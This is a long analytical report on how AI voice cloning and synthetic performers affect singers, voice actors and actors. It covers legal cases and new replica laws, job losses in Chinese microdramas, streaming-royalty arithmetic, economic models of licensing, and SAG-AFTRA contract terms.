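FAMM says both versions infringe Smith's rights. It suspects that AI trained on her catalogue wrote the words and tune as well as altering the voice. Walker says he used AI only on the vocals. If FAMM is right, it wants a share of the song's copyright, which it would divide among her co-writers, according to Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race*. That share would also bring in money from Aragon's version, because she sings the same words and tune.

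That part of the claim looks hard to prove. FAMM would normally have to show that "I Run" copied a substantial part of a particular song, and training a model on Smith's catalogue would not by itself make its output a copy. BBC's *Jorja Smith's record label hits out at 'AI clone' song* reports that nobody has established whether her recordings were in Suno's training data.

FAMM has better evidence about how HAVEN. promoted the first version. English law has no general right of publicity, but a performer can sue for "passing off" if someone damages the performer's business by misleading the public into thinking that the performer took part in or endorsed a product. Rihanna won such a case in 2015 over a T-shirt that Topshop had sold with her photograph on it. The hashtag could help FAMM show that HAVEN. encouraged the mistake, which would be much harder to show from the voice alone.

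### The voice actors' case against Lovo

*Lehrman v. Lovo* tests whether lesser-known performers have any protection. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are New York voice actors who sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr, Lehrman for $1,200 and Sage for $400. They say the buyers, who turned out to work for the AI voice company Lovo, promised to use Lehrman's recordings only for academic research and Sage's only as test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 they heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast. Lovo had been selling copies of their voices to subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

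In July 2025, Judge Oetken ruled in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) on which of the actors' claims could go ahead, assuming the facts they alleged were true. He dismissed the copyright claim over the cloned voices because section 114(b) permits imitation, even by advanced software. He also dismissed the federal trademark claims because the actors' clients paid for the voices themselves, so the voices were the product and not a sign of who had made or endorsed it.

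But the judge allowed their claims for breach of contract and under New York's publicity law, which doesn't require a performer to be famous. He rejected the argument that the invented names protected Lovo, because accepting it would create a huge loophole. A record label couldn't escape the same law by copying a session singer's voice and giving the copy an invented name.

The ruling helps performers much less if they suspect that their voices were blended with other people's. Lehrman and Sage alleged that their clones were direct copies, not composites of many people. The judge relied on that allegation and contrasted copying a voice "whole cloth" with borrowing attributes such as tone or pitch. He didn't have to decide how many borrowed attributes would be too many.

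New York's law may also cover less than the ruling suggests. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, argues that the law essentially covers advertising and may not cover selling the cloned voice. If that is right, an owner who copied a New York singer's voice might be liable for using it in advertisements but not for selling an album made with it.

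This case may never provide an answer, because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company shuts down and sells its assets, and Oetken paused the lawsuit on 28 May 2026. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). If 1,000 voice actors joined the case and split all of that equally, each would get about $245 before legal costs.

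Famous performers can often get results without a court judgment. In 2024 Scarlett Johansson, who had declined an offer to provide a chatbot voice for OpenAI, complained that one of its voices sounded like her. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actor. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) warn in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* that less famous voice actors face more risk, because people who misuse voices have reason to choose targets with weak legal protection.

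### New laws on digital replicas

Lawmakers have started to write rules specifically for AI copies:

| Law or proposal | Status | Basic rule | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Nobody may knowingly publish an imitation of an identifiable person's voice without permission | General-purpose song generators |
| California's AB 2602 | In force since January 2025 | Some vague contract clauses allowing replicas are unenforceable | Specific clauses remain valid, even if the pay is poor |
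| California's AB 1836 | In force since January 2025 | A replica of a dead performer needs the heirs' consent | Satire, documentaries and some other uses |
| The federal NO FAKES Act | A Senate committee approved it in June 2026 | Everyone would control realistic replicas of their own voice and appearance | Voices and faces that match nobody |
| Denmark's likeness proposal | The government proposed it in 2025 and planned to start in March 2026 | Publishing a realistic imitation would need consent | It would apply only in Denmark |

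The ELVIS Act defines a voice as a sound, real or simulated, that people can readily identify with a particular individual. It covers songs as well as advertisements, and the singer doesn't have to be famous. A label with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

Tennessee also holds technology companies liable for distributing tools designed mainly to make unauthorised copies (Walker, 2026, *The Sound of AI*). A website offering "sing as Taylor Swift" would be an obvious target. Suno probably would not be, even though it can produce a voice that listeners mistake for a real singer's, because most people use it for other things.

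California's AB 2602 deals with performers who sign away their replicas. A clause is unenforceable only if it fails in all of the following ways:

- It lets the company use a replica for work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- It doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
- The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union contract covering them.

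An actor with no lawyer or union who signs a contract allowing replicas "for any purpose" could therefore still refuse to let the studio use one. But if the contract named two sequels that would use the replica, the clause would be valid even if the actor had no lawyer or union and was paid $100.

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right against unauthorised replicas. Companies would be liable for producing or distributing them, and online platforms would have to remove them. Licences would last at most ten years, and penalties could reach $750,000, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. The 2025 version covered only highly realistic copies that people could readily identify as a particular individual, so a synthetic artist who resembled no real person would fall outside it.

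The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, the last action listed in US Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). Both houses still have to pass it. If they don't before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Denmark's proposal would put a similar right into copyright law. People could object to realistic digital imitations of their voice or appearance, and performers would have separate protection against imitations of their performances. Both rights would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody.

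### Dead performers

California's AB 1836 gives a dead performer's heirs control over replicas for 70 years if the performer's voice or likeness had commercial value at the time of death. Anyone who uses a replica in a film or recording without consent owes at least $10,000. In Tennessee, the heirs' right lasts ten years, then continues for as long as they keep using it commercially.

Heirs may sell the use of a dead performer's likeness for work the performer would have turned down. Performers can prevent this by leaving instructions. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death.

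In January 2024, the podcast Dudesy released an hour-long comedy special in an imitation of George Carlin's voice. The estate of Carlin, who died in 2008, sued within weeks. A spokesperson for the podcast then said that a human had written the script. The makers settled that April and agreed to take the special down, so no court ruled on whether they had needed permission under the older rules.

Misleading buyers can be illegal even if a performer's heirs agree to it. A Michael Jackson fan sued Sony and Jackson's estate, alleging that an impersonator had sung several tracks on the posthumous 2010 album *Michael*. California's Supreme Court held that consumer protection law could apply to Sony's claims that the singing was Jackson's, Walker reports. Sony and the estate removed the songs from streaming services and settled. By the same reasoning, fans could sue an owner who sold a synthetic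 singer as a real human, even if the singer copied no real performer.

### Free speech

Rules on replicas can also block jokes, criticism and films about real events. Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns about the NO FAKES Act before the committee approved it, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, oppose the bill. NetChoice argues that platforms would have a financial reason to remove lawful material whenever someone complained.

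Suppose a platform expects to earn $50 from a parody video but could face the full $750,000 penalty if a court decided the video was an unauthorised replica. Leaving the video up would lose the platform money on average if the chance of that penalty were more than 1 in 15,000 ($50 ÷ $750,000). Few platforms would pay a lawyer to estimate such a small risk, so they would probably remove the video.

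This objection is much weaker when a company wants to replace a singer. In 2001 California's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, because he had added too little of his own to their likenesses. An AI album that offers fans a singer's voice in place of the singer's own records is closer to those T-shirts than to a parody. Lawmakers could address much of the objection by explicitly protecting commentary and penalising false complaints, while still requiring consent for substitutes.

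### Learning from recordings

Performers have weaker rights over AI training than over replicas of themselves. Training a model usually involves copying recordings, and the owner of a recording can object to the copying. Labels own most successful recordings, so a signed singer generally has to rely on the label to sue or to share any licence income. An independent singer who owns the masters can sue an AI company directly.

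Even a copyright owner may lose a lawsuit over AI training, because American courts haven't settled when training counts as "fair use", which needs no permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained chatbots on books, although one judge required a trial over pirated copies. Companies that make song generators might have a weaker defense, since the generators' output competes directly with the recordings they were trained on.

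Lehrman and Sage owned their recordings, but Oetken still dismissed this claim because they never explained in their complaint what training was or how it involved copying. He let them try again, but the bankruptcy interrupted that attempt.

The right of publicity is unlikely to stop a label from licensing a singer's recordings for AI training. The singer Debra Laws sued Sony after her record company licensed a sample of her singing for a 2002 song by Jennifer Lopez. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that copyright law overrode her claim, because Sony had permission to use the recording. A label that licensed its catalogue for training would have a similar defence if a singer objected, as long as the model didn't produce a recognisable copy of the singer's voice.

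A group of artists that sued Suno and Udio's owner in October 2025 also relied on a privacy law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, according to Walker. The law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a "voiceprint", and it allows damages of $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. The label's ownership of the recording would not obviously defeat such a claim, because the voiceprint belongs to the singer. But the artists would have to show that the software extracted something that could identify them, not just general patterns of singing.

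European performers have somewhat more protection because they hold their own related rights in recordings of their performances, including a right to control copying. However, they usually transfer these rights to the label. EU law entitles them to fair payment for the transfer, which could support a claim to part of the licensing income but doesn't let them stop AI training on the recordings.

### Consent in the small print

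Labels are now asking for AI rights in individual contracts. In a contract for Paul Harris, who worked on Alok and Khalid's track "Dive into Me", the Sony-owned German label B1 Recordings gave itself "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use recordings in generative AI systems. Wieduwilt reports this in *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts*, which summarises a *Billboard* investigation from April 2026.

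Harris's manager, Jimmy Hession, objected and won him the right to approve individual uses. But Harris can't veto a blanket licence that gives an AI company all or much of Sony's catalogue, so a developer he turned down could still get the track by licensing it along with thousands of others. Since AI companies need a lot of music, blanket licences probably matter more than individual ones.

Other companies have similar terms. A 2025 agreement from the French distributor Believe lets the company license music for training and testing AI models, and one of BMG's German contracts includes an "AI Right". Executives at Warner and Universal have promised that artists can choose whether to take part in AI music. Wieduwilt reports that these promises cover songs made with an artist's voice or style, but not the use of recordings to train AI models.

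California's AB 2602 would probably not invalidate a clause that covers only training. The law deals with replicas that do a performer's work, and a model trained on Harris's track doesn't have to produce a replica of Harris. A performer could therefore refuse to let a label make a replica but still help train an AI competitor by agreeing to the training clause.

Performers with less bargaining power may not get even a partial veto. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors, very few of whom had legal representation or union protection. One actor's agent asked a television client to promise not to use the recording for AI. The client refused, and the actor turned down the job. An actor without an agent might not know to ask, or might need the money too much to turn down the work.

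### Why companies might prefer an invented performer

Stricter rules on replicas of real performers make synthetic artists more attractive, because a company needs no consent from a performer or their heirs if the singer it invents resembles no real person.

The ten-year limit on licences in the NO FAKES Act would add to the difference. Suppose a company had to stop using a replica after ten years. If the replica would have earned the same amount every year for ever, the company would lose 42% of the replica's present value, at the major labels' 9% cost of capital. If the income fell by 10% a year, the company would lose about 15%. The company could try to renew the licence, but the performer could then hold out for more money.

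Consent from an unknown performer is cheap, though. Lovo paid Lehrman only $1,200, and a session singer might agree to an altered copy of their voice for a few times that. A label would hardly invent a voice just to avoid such a small fee. The rules matter more for well-known singers, but many companies would still pay to replicate a singer who already has an audience.

Weak rules could be worse for performers. If companies could copy any star without permission, they would have less reason to invent singers, but they could replace the star with a free imitation. The labels' trade body, the RIAA, supports the NO FAKES Act, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The bill would protect the labels' most valuable artists from imitators and still let the labels create synthetic artists.

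Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of invented performers by requiring payment for training as well. Suppose the owner of a synthetic singer had to pay 5% of the act's $1m income, split equally, to the 50,000 singers whose recordings trained the software. The owner would pay $50,000, but each singer would get only $1. This would slightly reduce the gain from replacing a human, but it wouldn't let any singer refuse to have their recordings used for training.

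## What happens to performers' work and income?

A performer can lose a job to a synthetic artist, earn less because more recordings share the same royalties, or have to accept worse terms because a company could now manage without them. The clearest job losses are in Chinese microdramas, where AI productions took over within months. Royalty losses still look small. Lost bargaining power is the hardest to measure, because a singer who accepts a lower fee still has the job.

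### Who is easiest to replace

Companies can most easily replace performers whom the audience doesn't know by name.

| Performer | Usual pay | Main threat | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session singer | Flat fee | Losing the job | A company may want a human vocal to secure its copyright |
| Voice actor | Flat fee | Losing the job, sometimes to a copy of their own voice | A voice that audiences recognise |
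| Extra | Daily wage | Losing the job | Union rules, where they exist |
| Maker of background music | Flat fee or royalty | Losing both commissions and streams | Very little |
| Star | Royalty or share of profits | Smaller royalties | Fans who want that person |

Musicians who make background music are in the worst position because Spotify's Perfect Fit Content programme had already released many of them under invented names. Stars are safer because their fans won't usually accept another singer instead, and because concerts give stars an income that doesn't depend on recordings.

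### Actors in Chinese microdramas

In 2025 the Chinese film town of Hengdian was crowded with microdrama crews. Cheng Qiao, an actor there, could earn 800–1,500 yuan ($118–$221) a day and more than 10,000 yuan in a good month, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). In February 2026 ByteDance, which owns the Chinese version of TikTok, launched a much better video generator, Seedance 2.0. AI-generated series made up over 95% of the microdramas released in China from January to March, up from almost none a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026).

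By July, pay had fallen by more than 50% for leading actors and by more than 80% on average for mid-tier actors, while extras were getting less than 100 yuan (about $15) a day. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) attributes these figures to the state broadcaster CCTV but doesn't explain how CCTV collected them. The percentage falls could refer to daily rates or to total income. Extras' pay also varies by place. In June, China Daily (2026) put it at 100–300 yuan a day in Guangfeng, another production centre. Extras' pay was already low before AI, with some working long shifts for 10 yuan an hour, according to Egypt Independent.

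The 95% figure exaggerates how far live-action work has fallen, because it partly reflects a surge in cheap new series. The AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's article contains some obvious errors, so its figures should be treated with caution. According to the summary, producers released about 128,000 microdramas in the first quarter, nearly four times the previous year's total, and 122,000 of them were AI-made, leaving about 6,000 live-action series. If producers released about 33,000 series in 2025, nearly all of them live-action, the earlier rate was roughly 8,000 a quarter. Live-action releases would then have fallen by about 25%.

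Filming probably fell much further, since many of the series released early in the year had been shot before Seedance 2.0 came out. One executive in Xi'an estimated a drop of 70–80%.

Actors couldn't save these jobs by working for less. According to the same summary, a live-action series in 2025 cost 300,000–400,000 yuan and took three to five days to shoot. At 1,500 yuan a day, Cheng would have cost at most 7,500 yuan, or about 2% of the budget. An AI series costs less than 100,000 yuan, and sometimes less than 20,000. Even if Cheng had worked for nothing, the live-action series would have cost around three times as much as an AI one.

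AI wasn't the only cause. In 2025 ByteDance's microdrama app, Hongguo, paid producers 200,000–350,000 yuan per series. It ended its guaranteed deals with mid-sized live-action producers in February 2026, partly because the cost of attracting users had strained its finances. Some of those series might have disappeared even without AI. Hongguo later introduced new support for live-action series, and work has picked up slightly since May. In November the national broadcasting regulator also repeated its support for live-action microdramas (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*).

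This industry directly employed about 219,000 people in 2024, including crew and other staff, according to Yicai Global's *China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI*. Some actors have found other performing work. Luo Xinyuan, 21, now plays a martial-arts heroine at a Hengdian theme park for nearly 13 hours a day in high season, and told Chen she feels more secure than she did when filming. Others have left acting. Zhang Xiaolei went back to farming, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Cause Actor Unemployment in China* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage.

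Audiences don't seem to have objected much. In *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), Oksana, a 26-year-old actor whose microdrama work has almost disappeared, said she was "obsessed" with the AI series that replaced it. China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reports that producers are also starting to use AI actors in advertising.

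### Sharing the royalty pool

In music, synthetic artists can reduce a singer's income without taking any work from that singer. Suppose a streaming service has a $5m royalty pool and 1,000m streams, all of human recordings, so each stream earns half a cent. The table shows what happens when synthetic artists get 50m streams.

| | Human streams | Synthetic streams | Pool | Paid for human recordings | Change |
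|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000m | 0 | $5m | $5m | – |
| Synthetic streams are extra | 1,000m | 50m | $5m | $4.76m | −4.8% |
| Synthetic streams replace human ones | 950m | 50m | $5m | $4.75m | −5.0% |
| Extra, and the pool grows by 5% | 1,000m | 50m | $5.25m | $5m | 0 |
| Extra, but the service removes 85% as fraud | 1,000m | 7.5m | $5m | $4.96m | −0.7% |

If the synthetic streams add to human streams rather than replace them, human recordings have 1,000m of 1,050m streams and get 95.2% of the money. Each stream pays 4.8% less, so all singers lose income in proportion to their streams. A star with 100m streams loses about $24,000, and a singer with 100,000 streams loses about $24.

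If the synthetic streams replace human ones, each stream is still worth half a cent, but the performers who lose listeners bear the whole loss. For example, if makers of background music had 100m streams and lose 50m of them to synthetic music, their income halves and no other performer's changes.

The pool grows only if the service takes in more money. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) reports that services pass on about 65–70% of their revenue. New subscribers, higher prices or more advertising would therefore add to the pool, but an existing subscriber playing more AI music would not. If synthetic artists brought in 5% more revenue, human singers would lose nothing in the first case. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that the pool could also shrink if bad AI music drove listeners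 away.

Removing fraudulent streams helps human singers only if the service returns the withheld money to the royalty pool. Pro-rata revenue sharing makes fraud tempting because someone with an unlimited supply of fake streams could take nearly all the royalties. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) presents a model in which artists still do best by being honest, as long as the technology for faking streams stays below a certain level of power. That limit depends on the artists' shares of real streams.

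A user-centric payment system would also help. It divides each subscriber's payment only among the artists that subscriber played. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero give an example with two artists and three subscribers, who each pay $1. The first subscriber plays artist A 100 times, the second plays artist B 10 times, and the third plays A 10 times and B 20 times. A pro-rata pool gives A $2.36 and B $0.64, while a user-centric system gives A $1.33 and B $1.67. If A were a synthetic artist whose music one person played all night, B, a human artist, would earn far more under the second system. Fraud would also be less profitable, because a fake account could direct only its own subscription money.

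Fully AI-generated tracks have a modest effect on royalties for now, since they get 1–3% of Deezer's streams and many of those streams are fraudulent. If they cut royalties by 1%, a singer who received $10,000 a year would lose $100. A singer who hadn't recouped an advance would lose no cash immediately but would take longer to recoup. A session singer paid a flat fee would lose nothing this way.

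### CISAC's forecast

The best-known forecast is much gloomier. *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) forecasts that 24% of music creators' income and 21% of film and television creators' income will be at risk by 2028. CISAC, an international body for societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, commissioned the forecast and uses it to argue for stronger legal protection, so it has an interest in a high figure.

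To make its forecast, PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) divides songwriters' and composers' royalties by source and projects each source to 2028 without AI. It then estimates how much AI would take, using rates of up to 30% for digital services and about 22% for television and radio. The result depends on those rates, which came from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and other industry experts, not from observed losses. The collecting societies and CISAC's staff also helped check the assumptions.

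The forecast loss is relative to a future without AI. Music creators would collect about €12bn in 2028 instead of €16bn, but they collected about €10bn in 2023, so their income would still rise by about a fifth before inflation.

PMP Strategy also expects AI to add little new money to streaming. It projects that in 2028, about €10bn of AI music's streaming revenue will come from replacing human music and only €1.4bn will be extra. If that is right, streaming revenue is unlikely to grow enough to protect human singers.

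But the forecast may already be too high. It predicted that AI music would take about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025, whereas Deezer reported that AI tracks made up about 0.5% of its streams that November. Deezer is only one service, and it excludes these tracks from its recommendations, but those facts alone don't easily explain a tenfold gap.

The forecast is also a poor guide to performers' losses. It covers songwriters, composers, screenwriters, directors and translators, but not singers or actors, and it leaves out voice cloning because that mostly concerns performers' rights. Translators who adapt scripts for dubbing and subtitles could lose 56% of their income, which is probably the most relevant figure for actors. If AI took over that much dubbing, the actors who record the voices would presumably lose work too.

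### Bargaining with a replacement available

A label can benefit from synthetic singers without releasing one. Suppose a singer's next album would earn a label $1m before it pays the singer, the singer has no other offer, and the two sides split the gain from working together equally. If the label has no alternative, the singer gets $500,000. If it could make $300,000 from a synthetic artist instead, the gain is only $700,000, and the singer gets $350,000. A star with devoted fans would lose much less, because a synthetic substitute would earn the label less. If the substitute would earn $20,000, the star would get $490,000.

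Performers on flat fees have less room to bargain. In a July 2026 Chinese-language article, *AI演员大举入场、短剧男主返乡卖菜，AI短剧半年110亿抢了谁的饭碗？*, TMTPost asks whether 500 yuan, about $74, is enough to buy the rights to an actor's likeness. That is less than Cheng used to earn in a day, and the buyer could use the likeness repeatedly.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 20 voice actors and found that those with long careers but few resources still had trouble identifying risky clients and couldn't enforce their terms. The actors were particularly worried about auditions because they send recordings to strangers before they have a contract. One client used an actor's audition in the finished work, though it later hired the actor for another job. Twenty interviews can't show how often this happens or how much income actors lose.

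Performers also weaken one another's position when they license their work separately. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a creator's outside option, or what they could earn by refusing a deal, as their normal independent income minus what they lose to AI music. That loss grows as other creators license their catalogues and the AI improves. The AI company has to offer only as much as the creator could earn by refusing, so each licence it signs can lower the price of the next.

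Suppose a singer would earn $10,000 a year independently. If AI trained on other people's music reduces that by $2,000, the company has to offer $8,000. If enough others sign that the loss reaches $6,000, the company has to offer only $4,000, and the singer can't recover the lost income by refusing. All the singers might be better off if none of them signed, but once most have signed, the rest have good reason to sign too.

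Singers with an unusual style are in a stronger position because the company can't reproduce that style by blending other catalogues. In the model, they tend to be the first to reject a standard contract, and the company loses the most when they leave.

Zhang and colleagues assume this loss of income rather than measuring it. They also treat licensing and independent release as alternatives, although a singer can often do both. The company would then have to compensate the singer only for the extra harm from that singer's own licence, which could be almost nothing if the AI has already learned from thousands of other singers.

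To compare royalties with fixed fees, the researchers trained a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it without each artist in turn to measure that artist's actual contribution. Two methods for estimating these contributions were so inaccurate that, by the paper's standard, a royalty was better than a fixed fee for at most one of the 22. But a fixed fee doesn't rise if the AI service succeeds.

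### How paying for training can cost a singer sales

Paying performers for training data can raise their incomes and still reduce demand for their work, as *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, November 2026) shows in a model.

The model has two creators, one better than the other, who sell through the same platform. The platform also sells AI-generated work, and its AI is trained on both creators' work. Each customer buys one item. A creator's work suits some customers better than others, but the AI can match anyone's taste exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's. Creators pay a fixed cost to stay, and if they leave, they take their training data with them.

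The table applies the model's formulas to one of the paper's own examples, treating the creators as singers and scaling the results to 1,000 customers. Singers get 30% of the revenue from their own songs. If the law requires payment for training, they also share 30% of the AI revenue equally.

| | No payment for training | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human song | $3.51 | $6.25 |
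| Price of an AI song | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker singer's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger singer's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker singer's income | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger singer's income | $367 | $904 |
| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |

Without payment for training, the platform would like to charge more for human songs and move customers to AI songs, which are more profitable. But the weaker singer has a fixed cost of $52, and if her sales fell any further, she would leave and the AI would get worse. The platform therefore keeps human songs cheap enough for her to cover her costs.

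When the platform has to pay for training, the weaker singer gets $763 from AI sales, so she will stay even if nobody buys her songs. The platform can then raise the price of human songs to $6.25. The weaker singer loses all her customers and the stronger singer loses most of his, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. Both singers still earn more than they did.

Customers are worse off because human songs cost more. The platform makes $400 less in this example, so it would pay only if the law required it. In other versions of the model, where staying costs creators more, the platform prefers to pay.

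Under the payment rule, human sales fall further as the AI improves. Once AI songs are as good as the stronger singer's, nobody buys either singer's songs, and their only income is from training. Without the rule, human sales stay the same as the AI improves, because the platform still needs to keep the weaker singer.

The result also depends on how easy the AI is to use and how the platform divides the money. If customers need a lot of effort to get what they want from the AI, the weaker singer keeps some sales even with the payment rule. If the platform pays according to how much each singer's work improves the AI, the weaker singer gets $555 instead of $763. A singer whose work adds very little might not earn enough to stay.

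### Does this apply to a record label?

The model fits a service, such as a stock-photo site, that needs a steady supply of new work from creators who can leave. It could also apply to independent musicians who license new songs to an AI company for a few years at a time.

The model fits a label's relationship with its signed singers much less well. In the model, the weaker singer has some protection because she can withdraw her training data, but a label usually owns the recordings and can keep licensing them after the singer leaves. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that permanent rights would give the platform less reason to protect a creator's sales. A label could therefore replace a singer without first paying for training, and the singer could lose sales without new income to offset the loss.

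The high payments in the model also depend on having only two creators. In the example, the singers' share of AI revenue is $1,526, which would give each singer about 3 cents if it were divided among 50,000 of them. Losing one singer would hardly affect the AI, so the platform would have no reason to protect that singer's sales.

Subscribers to a streaming service pay one monthly fee, so the service can't move them to AI music by charging more for human songs. It could get a similar result by recommending AI tracks more often or putting them in its playlists. A service that no longer needs singers to make a living from their songs would have less reason to promote those songs.

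### New work for lyricists and small producers

Cheap tools can also create work for people who couldn't get started before. Telisha Jones, the lyricist behind Xania Monet, got a record deal without having to sing. In China, three people born after 2000 made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery series about monsters. Its first three episodes each got more than a million likes. Hu Hai, one of the three, said small teams could rarely afford to make something like it with cameras and actors (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*).

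Some former animators, cinematographers and effects artists are now helping to build AI systems that write and generate microdramas, according to Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026). But as the title suggests, these systems let a studio employ far fewer people on each series.

The Chinese figures allow a very rough estimate of how much work AI production creates. According to the summary of Caixin's article, some larger companies can make a 100-minute series in three to seven days. A team that takes a week could make 13 in a quarter, so the 122,000 AI series released in the first quarter would have required about 9,400 teams. Teams of ten would mean 94,000 jobs, and one-person teams would mean only 9,400. Even the higher figure is less than half of the 219,000 people the industry directly employed in 2024, and hardly any of the new jobs are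 for actors.

The new work doesn't necessarily pay well either. Graduates at some AI production companies earn 5,000 yuan a month before tax, half of what Cheng made in a good month. Because anyone can now make a series, competition has cut the price of contract work from 800–1,000 yuan per finished minute to 200, which is close to the cost of the computing. Most of the savings seem to go to the companies that commission or distribute the work.

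Performers with a following can sell access to their voices. Holly Herndon, Grimes and Sevdaliza have released AI models of their voices and generally ask for about half the royalties on songs that use them, according to *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The singer SENAIDA lets listeners remix an album with AI and divides the profits equally with them. These arrangements bring in money without more studio time, but an unknown session singer would struggle to find customers.

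Many musicians use AI in their own work, though this use may have peaked. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite a survey by the distributor Ditto Music in which 48% of artists used AI to make music, a smaller share than in 2023. A songwriter who can make a convincing demo at home with AI doesn't have to pay for a studio or a singer. That saving may help the songwriter finish more songs, but part of it is money a session singer would have earned.

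## How do union contracts change the calculation?

Union contracts can make a synthetic artist more expensive, but its owner still doesn't have to deal with refusals to work or requests for a raise. In the United States, the major record labels already owe a tiny payment for some synthetic singers, and advertisers owe a much larger one for some synthetic actors. The Hollywood studios refused to pay a set fee but agreed to justify each synthetic actor to the union, SAG-AFTRA, and could owe damages if they can't.

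These contracts use three tools. They require consent and pay for a digital replica, charge the company for using a synthetic artist, or make it show a good reason for using one. SAG-AFTRA's contracts for different industries combine the tools differently:

| Contract | Replica of a performer | Payment for a synthetic artist | Reason needed for a synthetic artist | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
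| Sound recordings | Consent and pay | A small share of streaming receipts | None | 31 December 2026 |
| Advertisements | Consent and pay | 1.5 session fees plus use fees, if a human also appears | Saving money can't be the main one | 31 March 2028 |
| Film and television | Consent and pay, with exceptions | Negotiated each time | "Significant additional value" | 30 June 2030 |

### What labels owe for a synthetic singer

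In April 2024, SAG-AFTRA's members approved the Sound Recordings Code, a contract with Warner, Sony, Universal, Disney and most of their subsidiary labels (SAG-AFTRA, *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved*, 2024). Under the code, "artist", "singer" and "royalty artist" refer only to humans. This presumably stops a label from naming a persona it owns as the artist and paying the artist's share to itself.

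When a label releases a "purely synthetic voice track", it has to pay streaming contributions to the Sound Recordings Distribution Fund, which shares out money among session singers. It pays as though a person had sung the track, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) explains. But the AI appendix to the code, published by SAG-AFTRA, sets several conditions:

- The voice gives the clear impression of an individual human, but nobody could recognise it as a particular one.
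- The label made the voice with generative AI, without altering a real singer's voice or engaging a singer for a recording session.
- The voice replaces artists whom the label would have engaged under the code.
- American copyright law protects the recording.

The copyright condition could exempt the recordings that use the fewest people. A wholly generated recording probably has no copyright in the United States, so the label would owe nothing for it. If the label added enough human work to copyright the recording, it would owe the payment. This adds a small cost to hiring a producer, though the labels may have reasoned that they shouldn't pay for a track anyone could copy.

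A label could also argue that it would never have hired a singer for the track, especially if the track was low-budget background music. If it hired a session singer and altered the voice, it would owe the singer for the session but no synthetic payment, and the union would probably be happy with that.

The payment is small in any case. SAG-AFTRA gives the streaming rate as 0.36% of worldwide receipts, capped at 0.55% of American receipts. If a synthetic track brings in $1m, half of it from the United States, the basic rate comes to $3,600, but the cap lowers the payment to $2,750. A human singer with a 25% royalty would earn $250,000.

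### Replicas under the labels' code

The code gives singers much more say over replicas of their voices. Before a label releases a recording that features a replica, the singer must consent in a separate document that describes the intended use. Consent generally covers one project, and an album counts as a single project. The label can get blanket consent for a series of concerts or live-streamed performances, or when it buys rights or royalties from an artist who has earned at least $7m in royalties. It needs no consent for uses that the First Amendment protects.

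The code counts a voice as a replica only if the label made it "exclusively" from recordings of one singer's voice. In the code's example of a "Digital ABBA", four separate replicas of the group's members would each need consent, but one new voice blended from all four would be synthetic and need none. A label that wanted to avoid asking a singer for consent might therefore be tempted to mix in somebody else's recordings.

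The minimum payment to session singers is also low. When a label uses a session singer's replica, it must pay the singer for at least three "sides" per project (a side is roughly one song). If an album counts as one project for pay as well as for consent, a label could release twelve songs in the replicated voice and pay the singer for only three.

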